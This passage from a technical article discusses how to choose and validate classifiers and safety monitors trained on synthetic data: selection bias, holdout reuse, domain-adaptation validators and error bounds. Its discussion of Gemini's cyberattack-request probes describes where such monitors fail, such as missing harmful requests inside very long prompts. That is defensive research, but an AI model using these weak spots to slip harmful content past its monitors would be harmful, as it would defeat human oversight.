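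To check that the probes had learned more than vocabulary, the team trained a classifier on word statistics from the same synthetic messages. It did far worse than the Attention probe on the evaluation datasets. Single words can still cause false positives. The Attention probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

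The team also drew calibration curves, which compare a probe's scores with how often the cases really are high-stakes. If a probe is well calibrated, about 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 are high-stakes. These probes mostly scored too low, so a developer who set the threshold at 0.5 would tend to miss high-stakes cases, even with a good AUROC. Real development data is therefore especially useful for setting the threshold. Calibration was worst on Mental Health and MTS Dialog, though MTS Dialog has only 86 test examples, too few for a reliable curve.

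McKenzie and colleagues then took probes trained on synthetic messages and trained them further on a small balanced sample from the development splits. With 32 examples the mean AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.94, and with 256 it passed 0.97, ahead of the best prompted model. Probes trained on the 256 real examples alone did worse, so the synthetic data still helped at that size. The choice among the Attention, Softmax and Mean probes made little difference. This supports Zhu and colleagues' objection, since a few dozen real labels improved results more when used for training than when used to choose the type of probe.

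### How much choosing the best score inflates it

Choosing on a development split makes the winner's score on that split too high. To see by how much, suppose $k$ models all have true accuracy $p$, and the developer scores each on the same $n$ examples. Each score varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If the models' errors are independent and $n$ is fairly large, the scores behave like $k$ separate draws from a normal distribution, and the developer keeps the highest. Its expected value is

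$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] \approx p + m_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent standard normal draws. It is about 1.16 for five models, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

With 20 models of true accuracy 0.80 and 200 examples, the standard deviation of each model's score is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/200} \approx 0.028$. On average, the best validation score is too high by $1.87 \times 0.028 \approx 0.053$, which puts it at about 0.85. The next table gives the same calculation for other sizes, in percentage points.

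| Examples | Best of 5 models | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 14.2 |
| 200 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The size of the development split matters more than the number of models. Going from 20 models to 100 increases the bias by about a third, while cutting the split to a quarter of its size doubles it. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives the general rule that, for $k$ models fixed in advance and $n$ examples, the largest error grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$.

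Real candidates differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score gives a better model on average, as well as an inflated score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for both effects. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the measured scores, and $h^2$ the share of their variance that comes from true differences in quality. On average, the winner is truly better than the typical candidate by $h^2\sigma m_k$, and its score overstates its quality by $(1-h^2)\sigma m_k$. Suppose the 20 models above also differ in true accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.028, so that half the variance is real. Then $\sigma$ is 0.04, and the winner scores about 7.5 points above average but is truly about 3.7 points better.

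Choosing among similar models inflates the best score less, because they tend to be right and wrong on the same examples. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected winning score in the main example falls from 0.853 to about 0.837.

In a well-known case of this kind of selection, Meta privately tested 27 variants on the public ranking Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses 27 as its reference number to calculate how large a lead a provider that tested this many variants would need to show a real advantage. The 27 variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly the 27 scores correlate.

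Yang and Chen also warn that it's easy to measure the wrong correlation. In one family of fine-tuned models, the correlation was 0.90 across all individual questions but only 0.46 for the score that determined the ranking. That score gave two benchmarks equal weight, so the smaller and noisier benchmark caused most of its variation. The same can happen when a developer averages AUROC over development sets of very different sizes.

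Selection bias was probably small for the high-stakes probes. The usual formula for sampling error in AUROC gives about 0.006 for the average over the four development splits. Picking the best of six equally good probes would add less than 0.01 to the score, so selection explains little of the fall from 0.95 to 0.916. The noise is still large enough to change the order of closely matched probes. The Attention probe scored highest on the development splits, but the Softmax probe scored slightly higher on the test sets.

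### What a separate test set corrects

A separate test set removes the selection bias because its examples weren't used to choose the model. In the main example, a drop from 0.85 on the validation set to 0.80 on the test set is normal and doesn't mean anything is wrong with the model.

But the test score is unbiased only for the source of the test examples. When the development split comes from that source too, the developer may pick a model that suits the source's peculiarities, which will also raise its test score. Suppose one probe is 92% accurate on a company's customer service chats and 78% accurate on its medical chats, while another is 89% accurate on both. A developer who chooses and tests on customer service chats will pick the first probe and correctly report 92%. A colleague who wants to use the probe on medical chats couldn't tell from that result that it is less accurate there.

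On the four datasets with development splits, the probes did about as well as the baselines. The two without, Aya Redteaming and Mental Health, show how much results can vary from source to source. On Aya Redteaming the probes beat every baseline except Llama-3.3-70B, with an AUROC of 0.90. On Mental Health they trailed every baseline, except that the Softmax probe beat a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter model.

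McKenzie and colleagues offer partial explanations. Judgements about the Aya prompts are unusually fuzzy, and human raters agreed on only 58% of the prompts. The judgements may also vary between language models. The two best classifiers on that dataset, the probe and the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, rely on the same language model. On Mental Health, the probes raised false alarms on very short posts without context, and on longer posts where people described depression but also how they were coping. The team does not know why the probes did worse than the baselines there.

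There are only two such datasets, and their results point in opposite directions, so they show no sign that choosing on development data systematically favoured the probes. The prompted baselines had also benefited from the same splits. The results do suggest that the ranking of monitors on four sources poorly predicts their ranking on a fifth.

The results for one of the fine-tuned baselines, Gemma-3-12B, suggest the same thing. It did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B on the four datasets with development splits, but worse on the other two. During development, the team had noticed that changing one training setting raised Gemma's AUROC on ToolACE from below 0.7 to about 0.9. They suspect that they tuned Gemma too little, but tuning that happened to suit the development sources would produce the same pattern.

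### Using the same real examples many times

The calculation above assumes that the developer lists the candidates before scoring them. In practice, developers look at the scores, change something and try again. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that this makes the model depend on the held-out data, so its score on that data can keep improving while its true performance does not.

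An extreme case shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a developer has 200 labelled examples, half of them positive, and 200 models that guess at random. The best model will score about 60%. Now suppose the developer reverses the predictions of each model that scored below 50% and combines all 200 by majority vote. Each model now agrees with the labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined model scores about 79% on the 200 examples, but 50% on new ones.

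In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues work out how many examples a developer needs to guard against this. If the developer fixes all the questions in advance, the number of examples has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions. If each question can depend on earlier answers and the developer sees exact scores, it may have to grow in proportion to the number of questions. Adding random noise to every reported score reduces this to roughly the square root of the number of questions, because the noise hides the small chance agreements that the voting trick relies on.

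Their reusable holdout goes further by hiding the held-out examples from developers, who can only submit a model to a program that compares its score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two scores are close, the program reports only that they are close. If they are far apart, it returns an estimate of the true score. The program can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the two scores are rarely far apart.

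Synthetic training data would make that condition hard to meet. The method relies on the training and held-out scores agreeing unless the model has overfitted, but a domain gap also makes them differ. A probe with an AUROC above 0.99 on synthetic data and about 0.92 on real data would trigger the second response almost every time and soon use up the disagreements the guarantee allows. A developer could avoid this by comparing two sets of real examples, but would need more real labels.

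Another remedy is to limit feedback. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a competition leaderboard that shows participants a new score only if it clearly improves on their previous best. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, under this rule, and the final rankings were very close to the originals. The restriction did little harm, but the original contest showed no sign of overfitting, so the replay didn't test whether the restriction prevents it.

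Such overfitting seems to be rare in large competitions. Kaggle scores every submission on a public test set during the competition and on a private one at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 competitions. Even with up to 35,000 submissions, the public scores matched the private ones closely, and the overfitting effects it found were mostly under one percentage point of accuracy. In one exception, described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), a team in a particle physics contest adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and fell from first place on the public ranking to eighth on the private one.

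Results on ImageNet are similarly reassuring. Researchers have used its 50,000 test images for years, and when a group collected new ones by the same procedure, accuracy fell but the better models generally stayed ahead. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes part of this resilience to similarity among the submitted models. It also cites evidence that having many classes helps, which is an advantage that a monitor lacks if it only separates risky conversations from harmless ones.

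These findings carry over poorly to a small development split. The competitions where Roelofs and colleagues found large gaps mostly had small test sets. One had a public set of only 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting from repeated use, about five times the combined size of the four development splits in the probe study. Limiting feedback won't reliably prevent overfitting on a small split either, since *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness of the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small. With a few hundred real labels, it's safer to choose a short list of candidates in advance, score each once on the development split, and run only the winner on the test set.

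## The third view: choose the model on different real data, or on real data without labels

A company about to launch a chat service has no conversations of its own to label. It may be able to get labelled conversations from another service, and soon after launch it will have thousands of its own without labels. The third view is that the company should use data like these to choose the model, because real data can expose flaws that all the synthetic data share.

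For example, fifty labelled conversations from someone else's chat service would probably show that the hypothetical monitor relies on length, unless risky conversations were also longer there.

### Validating on one real domain and testing on another

In *VisDA*, Peng, Usman and colleagues (2017) describe a competition they designed this way. Entrants used labelled renderings of 3D models as training data and had to recognise twelve kinds of object, such as buses, horses and knives, in real images.

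| Use | Images | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Renderings of 1,907 3D models | 152,397 |
| Validation | Objects cropped from COCO, a collection of photographs | 55,388 |
| Test | Objects cropped from frames of YouTube videos | 72,372 |

Entrants had labels for the training and validation images. A few weeks before the contest ended, they also received the test images without labels, and a server scored their predictions. They could use the unlabelled images in training, an approach called unsupervised domain adaptation. A parallel contest on street scenes used GTA5 for training, photographs from European cities for validation and images from a separate dashcam collection for testing.

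The organisers kept the two real domains apart to stop entrants tuning hyperparameters on the test data, which researchers in this field often did, partly because there were no established validation sets. They also wanted to imitate deployment, where a developer may not know the target domain during training, and to discourage methods built for one particular target. They warned that too much tuning on one domain could lower the score on the other.

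Peng and colleagues give only YouTube scores for the leading entrants, but they report both scores for five models of their own. AlexNet is an older image network, and ResNeXt-152 is a larger, newer one. The three adaptation methods, Deep CORAL, DAN and JMMD, train a network to represent synthetic and real images in statistically similar ways. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over the twelve classes.

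| Model | COCO (validation) | YouTube (test) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, no adaptation | 28.1 | 30.8 |
| ResNeXt-152, no adaptation | 41.2 | 38.6 |
| AlexNet with Deep CORAL | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| AlexNet with DAN | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| ResNeXt-152 with JMMD | 64.5 | 58.4 |

The five models rank in the same order on COCO and YouTube, so someone choosing among them on COCO would have picked the best one for YouTube. But neighbouring models in the list are at least four points apart, which makes this an easy test.

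COCO results were a worse guide to the level of accuracy on YouTube. The best model scored six points lower on YouTube than on COCO, even though an AlexNet trained on real images scores higher on YouTube (92% against 87%). Part of the drop may come from selection, since the organisers had tuned that model on COCO. Results for single classes differed much more between the two sets. AlexNet with DAN recognised 47% of bicycles on COCO and 18% on YouTube, but 32% of cars on COCO and 69% on YouTube.

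The winning entry reached 92.8% on YouTube, up from 45.3% before adaptation, and the next two reached 87.7% and 85.4%. A ResNeXt-152 trained on real YouTube images scored 93.4%. However, the entries' scores may be partly due to indirect use of the test labels. The organisers say some teams tuned their models against the test server and combined several models, and they guess that doing the same could have raised their own best result from 58.4% to about 80%. A separate validation domain doesn't prevent tuning on the test set if entrants can repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores.

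### When the validation domain is missing or unlike the test domain

Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, call this use of a validation domain fair but see two problems with it. A developer may not have a second labelled real domain, and even if they do, the best hyperparameters for it may not be the best for the test domain. They note that most research on domain adaptation has not followed VisDA's example.

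The first problem has no good solution, although labelled data from a neighbouring domain are often easier to get than labelled data from the target domain. For example, public collections of photographs and chatbot conversations already exist.

The second problem matters less if the developer mainly wants to catch bad failures. The validation domain then only has to lack the shortcut that the training data contain, and doesn't have to resemble the test domain. In the intensive care experiment with a planted misleading feature, the separate validation region did not match the test region either, yet choosing the model on it more than doubled the AUROC. On the unaltered records, which had no strong shortcut to catch, it brought no gain. Validating on a different real domain is therefore useful for rejecting a broken model, but may not help a developer choose between two sound ones.

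### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this idea to activation probes. The Google DeepMind team wanted to use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

Every stage mixes synthetic and real data, so this is not a pure case of training on synthetic data and testing on real data. The data include samples of real user traffic with personal details removed, prompts that security experts collected and labelled, synthetic multi-turn conversations, and very long prompts that the team assembled from real coding questions and public code.

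The team reports nine error rates on the test data, one for each kind of prompt. Its description of the splits lists validation data for only two of these kinds, ordinary short prompts and short harmful requests, though an appendix table of sample sizes also lists validation examples for several others, so the validation set may have been broader. Even the ordinary prompts differ between splits. The training prompts come from one Google product, and the validation and test prompts come from user traffic on another. Validation uses only non-coding prompts from that traffic, and testing uses only coding prompts.

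Kramár and colleagues deliberately set the threshold on a different kind of data from the test data. A threshold just high enough to avoid flagging everyday chat could still flag many harmless coding questions, because they look more like requests for help with an attack. If the validation set had also contained coding questions, the developer would have raised the threshold to suit them, and the test would not have shown how well the probe works on an unfamiliar kind of traffic.

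#### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold, the team combines the error rates $e_i$ on the validation sets into one number,

$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

and picks the threshold that makes it smallest. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed harmful requests, and 2 for false positives on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble harmful ones. The team wanted the probe almost never to flag ordinary prompts but could accept an occasional false alarm on a security question.

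On a validation set with only ordinary prompts and harmful requests, a probe might flag 0.5% of the ordinary prompts and miss 12% of the harmful requests at one threshold. Its weighted error would be (50 × 0.5 + 5 × 12)/55, or about 1.5%. At a lower threshold, it might flag 1.5% and miss 6%, for a weighted error of about 1.9%. The rule would pick the first threshold, even though the probe misses twice as many harmful requests there.

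The weights reflect a judgement about how much each kind of error matters, and they affect which monitor looks best. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed requests a weight of 1, but this led to very high miss rates, so they changed it to 5. They publish both sets of results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, has the lowest test error of all the monitors with the final weights but only the eighth lowest with the earlier ones.

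#### Choosing among 100 seeds

A probe's final weights depend partly on the random numbers it starts from. The team trained each type of probe from 100 random seeds, kept the probe with the lowest weighted error on the validation data, and reported its test error.

Choosing the seed on validation data lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across ten types of probe, compared with taking the median seed. The gain for a typical type was about 0.3 points, and for one type the chosen seed was worse than the median. Picking the best seed on the test data would have lowered the error by about 2.1 points on average, so choosing on validation data achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement. For the plain attention probe, the test error was 3.8% with the median seed, 3.5% with the chosen seed and 1.8% with the best seed.

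Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might close some of this gap. The rest is due to luck, which inflates the best of any 100 scores.

#### What the validation data did not show

The clearest warning in the study is also the plain attention probe, which missed 87.88% of the harmful requests in very long prompts. Its weighted test error of 3.53% largely hides this failure. (Applying the published weights to the probe's nine error rates gives about 7.3% instead, which is still low for a probe with such a gap.) If the validation set contained only short prompts, as the description of the splits indicates, choosing a seed or threshold on that set could not have accounted for this failure.

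The team dealt with the problem by changing the probe's design. Its preferred type averages the scores within short windows of text and takes the highest average, so a long stretch of harmless text can't dilute a harmful passage. This type missed 3.03% of the harmful requests in long prompts, although it hadn't trained on any long prompts. Training a plain attention probe on long prompts as well lowered its miss rate to 1.34%, but took 22 times as much compute.

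Some long prompts did influence the choice of design. The team used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The score included errors on a kind of long prompt that the team otherwise kept for testing. Kramár and colleagues think that this did little to contaminate their results, because the resulting designs also did well with a different language model and different datasets. But the plain attention probe did just as well on those datasets, so those results are weak evidence about performance on long prompts.

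### Scoring models on real data without labels

A developer with no labelled real data can still run each candidate model on real inputs and look at its outputs. A validator is a rule that turns those outputs into a score for choosing between models. Researchers have proposed many validators, and the three below work in quite different ways.

#### Prediction entropy

A classifier gives each input $i$ a probability $p_{ij}$ for each class $j$. The entropy of these probabilities,

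$$H(p_i) = -\sum_j p_{ij}\log p_{ij},$$

is zero when one class gets all the probability and highest when all classes get the same. For a monitor with two classes, probabilities of 95% and 5% give an entropy of 0.20, and 60% and 40% give 0.67. The developer averages the entropy over all the unlabelled real inputs and picks the model with the lowest average. The assumption is that a model which can separate the classes in real data will seldom be undecided about them.

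A model can also be confident and wrong. *Tune it the Right Way* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an artificial example in which the training data have two classes and the target data only one. An adaptation method made the two datasets look alike overall, which pushed part of the target data into the class it didn't contain. The model then misclassified many of those inputs with great confidence, so its entropy was very low. The same could happen to a monitor if half of its synthetic conversations are risky and almost none of the real ones are.

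#### Soft neighbourhood density

Saito and colleagues proposed a validator that measures how the real inputs group together. They assume that a good model gives similar outputs for inputs of the same class, so each input has many close neighbours.

1. Run the model on $N$ unlabelled real inputs, and scale each list of class probabilities to length 1. Call the result $f_i$.
2. Compute the similarity $S_{ij} = f_i^\top f_j$ between every two different inputs. It is 1 if the model gives them identical outputs.
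3. Turn each input's similarities into shares that add up to 1:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{S_{ik}/\tau}}.$$

4. Compute the entropy of each input's shares, average over the inputs, and pick the model with the highest average.

The constant $\tau$ is 0.05, which makes the shares of distant inputs negligible. If an input has two neighbours with similarity 1 and two with similarity 0.2, each close neighbour gets almost exactly half, and the entropy is $\log 2$, or 0.69. With four close neighbours it would be $\log 4$, or 1.39. A high entropy means that an input has many equally close neighbours, so the developer looks for the highest value.

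This validator can detect the mistake in the artificial example. If a model gives 100 real inputs the same output, each has 99 close neighbours and an entropy of 4.60. If a faulty adaptation splits them into two groups of 50, each has 49 close neighbours and the entropy drops to 3.89, however confident the predictions are.

A useless model that gives the same output for every input gets the highest possible score. Saito and colleagues therefore require the model to have learned the labelled training data well, which a developer can check from the training loss.

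#### Importance-weighted validation

The third validator estimates the error on real data from labeled synthetic examples, giving more weight to those that look real. This is the covariate shift correction described earlier, applied to validation examples instead of training examples.

As before, the weights come from a classifier that tells real inputs from synthetic ones. Let $q_i$ be the classifier's estimate of the probability that synthetic validation example $i$ is real. If the classifier trained on equal numbers of real and synthetic inputs, the example's weight is $w_i = q_i/(1-q_i)$. For each candidate model, the developer multiplies the error on each example by that example's weight and averages the results, then picks the candidate with the lowest average.

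Suppose half of the synthetic validation examples have a weight of 0.5 and the other half, which look more like real data, have a weight of 1.5. Model A is wrong on 10% of the first half and 30% of the second. Model B is wrong on 24% and 18%. Without the weights, A looks slightly better, with an error rate of 20% against 21% for B. With the weights, A's error rate is 25% and B's is 19.5%, so the developer picks B.

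The method has the same limits as the earlier correction, and it works badly when the classifier can separate synthetic from real data almost perfectly, because nearly all the weights are then close to zero and a few unusual synthetic examples determine the result. This is a serious drawback for synthetic images, which neural networks easily tell from real ones.

Deep embedded validation (DEV) is a version meant to make the estimate steadier. The weights should average 1, and DEV corrects the estimate according to how far their average is from 1. The correction divides by the variance of the weights, so the score can become enormous when the weights are almost equal.

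### How well these validators work

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) first looked at how researchers in the field were choosing their models. Of 35 papers with official code, 30 had code that used all the target-domain labels. Six papers reported using a reverse or importance-weighted validator, which needs no target labels, but the code for five of them used those labels.

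They then tested adaptation methods from 20 papers on eleven tasks, each with one image domain for training and another as the target, and recorded validator scores and true accuracy 1.36 million times. For each task they discarded models that did badly on the training domain and chose the remaining model with the best validator score. Averaged over the eleven tasks, accuracy was about 82% for the best available model, 68% for the model with the best DEV score, and 3% for the model with the best soft neighbourhood density score.

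On the tasks from Office31, a collection with 31 classes, the models picked by Saito and colleagues' selection method were right 3.2% of the time. That is 1 in 31, the accuracy of a collapsed model, which puts every image in the same class. Saito and colleagues had reported nearly optimal choices in 80% of their own tests, but they chose among a few settings close to the usual ones. Musgrave and colleagues tried 100 random settings for each training method, which probably produced many more collapsed models.

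The same team tested more validators in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022), using 1,000,000 checkpoints saved from ten adaptation methods on 31 tasks. For each validator, they computed the rank correlation between its scores and true accuracy, giving more weight to checkpoints near the top of either ranking. The correlation is 1 if the validator puts the checkpoints in the right order and −1 if it reverses the order.

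Ericsson and colleagues compared 15 validators on 21 tasks, including both real domains in VisDA. They trained six adaptation methods, each with ten settings. Unlike most earlier researchers, they split the target data into separate parts for adaptation, validation and testing. They found that the best validators worked better on images the model had not used for adaptation.

The table gives the rank correlations from both studies. The 2022 figures are for the 18 tasks from the Office31 and OfficeHome collections. A range covers several versions of one validator. The last column shows the average number of accuracy points Ericsson and colleagues lost by choosing models with the validator instead of with target labels.

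| Validator | Correlation, Musgrave and colleagues (2022) | Correlation, Ericsson and colleagues | Accuracy lost, Ericsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out labelled data from the training domain | 0.87 | 0.50 | 4.3 |
| Agreement between clusters and predictions | 0.76 | 0.62 | 3.6 |
| Prediction entropy | 0.44 | 0.30 | 7.7 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | −0.89 to −0.75 | −0.15 | 35.3 |
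| DEV | −0.10 to 0.30 | not tested | not tested |
| DEV with rescaled weights | 0.79 to 0.81 | not tested | not tested |

The second validator in the table groups inputs by the model's internal features and checks whether the groups match the predicted classes. It did well in both studies, but in the 2022 study its performance depended on which images were grouped. The correlation was 0.76 when the groups included training images and −0.21 when they contained only target images.

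In Ericsson and colleagues' experiments, choosing the model by entropy gave an average accuracy of 62.1%, worse than the unadapted model's 63.5%. Choosing by agreement with clusters gave 66.3%, and choosing with target labels gave 69.9%, so even one of the best validators achieved less than half of the possible gain.

In the 2022 study, some methods lost less compared with selection using labels, between 1.7 and 6.3 points. But these figures use the best validator for each adaptation method, which Musgrave and colleagues needed target labels to identify.

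#### Why the results may be worse for synthetic data

Ordinary accuracy on the training domain looks surprisingly good in the table. Rescaled DEV probably does well because rescaling keeps every weight between 0 and 2, which brings the score closer to ordinary accuracy. But most of these tasks involve fairly similar domains, such as product photographs and webcam pictures of the same kinds of object. On two other collections in the 2022 study, accuracy on the training domain was a poor guide. It may not distinguish between models at all when they are trained on rendered images. In VisDA, an AlexNet trained on renderings correctly classified 99.9% of new renderings and 28% of COCO images.

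Validators that reward varied predictions cause a different problem for monitors. One of those in the 2021 study, information maximisation, takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$H\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i\Big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i).$$

The score is highest when a model is confident about each input and uses all the classes equally often. This suits a balanced collection of photographs. But if one conversation in a thousand is risky, a perfect monitor that is certain of every answer scores only 0.008, while one that flags a random half of the conversations with equal certainty scores 0.69.

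For such a monitor, it is more useful to count how many real conversations it flags. If at most one conversation in a thousand is risky, the share of all conversations flagged is within 0.1 percentage points of the false positive rate. A developer can therefore set a threshold that keeps false alarms rare without labelling anything. The Gemini team similarly treats samples of ordinary traffic as harmless.

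The count doesn't measure how many risky conversations the monitor misses. The developer needs labelled risky examples to measure that. Musgrave and colleagues similarly warned in 2021 that relying on an inconsistent validator can waste time and money better spent on labelling the target data.

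## Does the score on synthetic data predict the score on real data?

Synthetic data can be used to choose between models if the models that score best on it also score best on real data. Predicting how well the chosen model will do on real data takes more than a correct ranking, because its error there may be far higher than its error on synthetic data. Theorists have looked for an upper bound on the real error, while most experiments measure whether the two scores are correlated.

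### A ceiling on the real error

The best-known ceiling comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to classifiers with two possible answers. Let $e_S(f)$ be the error of a model $f$ on the synthetic distribution and $e_R(f)$ its error on the real one. For every model in a given class, such as all networks with one architecture,

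$$e_R(f) \le e_S(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda.$$

- $e_S(f)$ is the synthetic error, which a developer can estimate from held-out synthetic examples.
- $d$ is a divergence between synthetic and real inputs. Take any two models in the class, and compare how often they disagree on synthetic inputs with how often they disagree on real ones. Half of $d$ is the largest difference that any pair shows. Estimating it takes real inputs but no real labels.
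- $\lambda$ is the error of the best joint model, meaning the lowest total of synthetic and real error that any single model in the class can reach. A developer can't measure it without real labels.

To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the best joint model. On real data, the error rate of $f$ is at most the error rate of $f^*$ plus the rate at which the two models disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ higher on real inputs than on synthetic inputs. On synthetic inputs it is at most $e_S(f)+e_S(f^*)$, because at least one of the models must be wrong whenever they disagree. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

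The term that needs real labels, $\lambda$, can be large even when $d$ is zero. In the earlier example where every cat is now labelled a dog and every dog a cat, the inputs are unchanged, so $d$ is zero. But any model that is right about an animal in the old data is wrong about it in the new data, so its two errors add up to 1 and $\lambda = 1$. Without real labels, a developer would see only a low synthetic error and zero divergence.

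Ben-David and colleagues suggest estimating the divergence by training a classifier to tell inputs from the two domains apart. If it misclassifies a share $q$ of the inputs from each domain, half the divergence is roughly $1-2q$. Suppose the synthetic error is 2% and $\lambda$ is 3%. If the classifier is right 55% of the time, half the divergence is 0.10 and the real error is at most about 15%. If it is right 99% of the time, half the divergence is 0.98 and the bound is 103%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Both bounds are optimistic, because a better classifier might find a larger divergence and the full theorem adds an allowance for the limited number of inputs.

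The ceiling also doesn't help much in choosing between models. Since $d$ and $\lambda$ are the same for the whole class, the model with the lowest synthetic error always has the lowest ceiling, but it may not have the lowest real error. For example, two models with ceilings of 15% and 16% could have real errors of 14% and 4%. A large gap doesn't necessarily change the ranking, though. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) gives conditions under which models rank the same way on synthetic and real data even though the distributions differ.

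### When synthetic data cover the real distribution

In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk assume that each input has the same correct label in both kinds of data, which rules out the example of the swapped cats and dogs. Performance on real data then depends on whether the generator can produce the inputs that occur in the real world.

Suppose no kind of input is more than $C$ times as common in real data as in synthetic data, so that $P_R(x)/P_S(x) \le C$ for every input $x$. If $C$ is 4, inputs that make up 1% of the synthetic data make up at most 4% of the real data. A model that is wrong on 1% of synthetic examples is therefore wrong on at most 4% of real ones.

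The paper's theorem covers a model $f_n$ trained on $n$ synthetic examples. With high probability,

$$e_R(f_n) - e_R(\text{best}) \lesssim \sqrt{\varepsilon + r_n}, \qquad r_n \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

"Best" is the best possible classifier, $\varepsilon$ measures how far the model class falls short of the true label probabilities, and the symbol $\lesssim$ omits a constant that depends on $C$. The bound for training on real data has the same form. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. If the ratio has no upper limit but its square has a finite average, the theorem still holds with a fourth root, and halving the bound takes 256 times as much data.

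Odunlami and colleagues tested this with points in a plane, where the real points lay in a ring and the synthetic points filled a disk that contained the ring. Networks trained on either kind improved at a similar rate, but with small training sets the synthetic results varied far more from run to run, because few of the synthetic points might fall in the ring. They advise generating many more synthetic examples than one would collect real ones.

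### When synthetic data miss part of the real distribution

A generator may never produce some inputs that occur in real data, and training on its output doesn't constrain what a model does on those inputs. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a flexible enough model class contains a model that is almost as good as possible on synthetic data and almost as bad as possible on the part of the real data that the generator misses. If that part is 30% of real conversations and every conversation has a clear label, a monitor could be right on all the synthetic data and wrong on that entire 30%.

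If the synthetic and real distributions don't overlap at all, there is a model $f$ with

$$e_S(f) \le e_S(\text{best}) + \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad e_R(f) \ge 1 - e_R(\text{best}) - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now a small error that depends on how flexible the class is. More synthetic data can't expose this model, because it differs from a good one only on inputs that never occur there.

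A model can score well on synthetic data and badly on real data even when the two look almost identical. Suppose a generator leaves the same invisible mark on every image, and no real photograph has that mark. A flexible network could answer correctly only when it detects the mark, which would make it right on every synthetic image and wrong on every photograph.

The theorem guarantees that such a model exists, but training may not find it. To test ordinary training, the team started with identical synthetic and real disks and gradually moved the synthetic one away. When they moved it across the boundary between the classes, one class disappeared from the training data, and the error on real data jumped from the lowest possible level to chance. Near the jump, some training runs still reached the lowest possible error, while others did no better than chance. When they moved the disk along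 the boundary, both classes stayed in the training data. The typical network still did much better than chance on real data after the disks stopped overlapping, though results varied widely between runs.

### A guarantee for models that can't change abruptly

A model can only be right on synthetic inputs and wrong on very similar real ones if its answers change abruptly. Ruling this out restores a guarantee. Let $g(x)$ be the model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities it gives the two classes. Its sign determines the answer. Let $g^*(x)$ be the true log-odds. Suppose that moving an input by one unit of distance changes $g$ by at most $L$ and $g^*$ by at most $L^*$. Then neither can change sign within a distance of

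$$r(x) = \min\left(\frac{|g(x)|}{L}, \frac{|g^*(x)|}{L^*}\right)$$

from $x$. For example, if $g(x)=3$, $L=2$, $g^*(x)=2$ and $L^*=4$, the radius is 0.5. If the model gives the best answer at $x$, it also gives the best answer at every input less than 0.5 away.

We can draw such a ball around every possible synthetic input that the model gets right. The model's error on real data exceeds the best possible error by at most the probability that a real input lies outside all the balls. This bound holds even if no real input is identical to a synthetic one.

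A developer can't compute this probability, because the radii depend on the true log-odds. Forcing $L$ to be small may also leave the model unable to learn the task, since it can then change only slowly. The theorem still helps explain why training on synthetic data often works when the two distributions don't overlap.

### Telling synthetic data from real data

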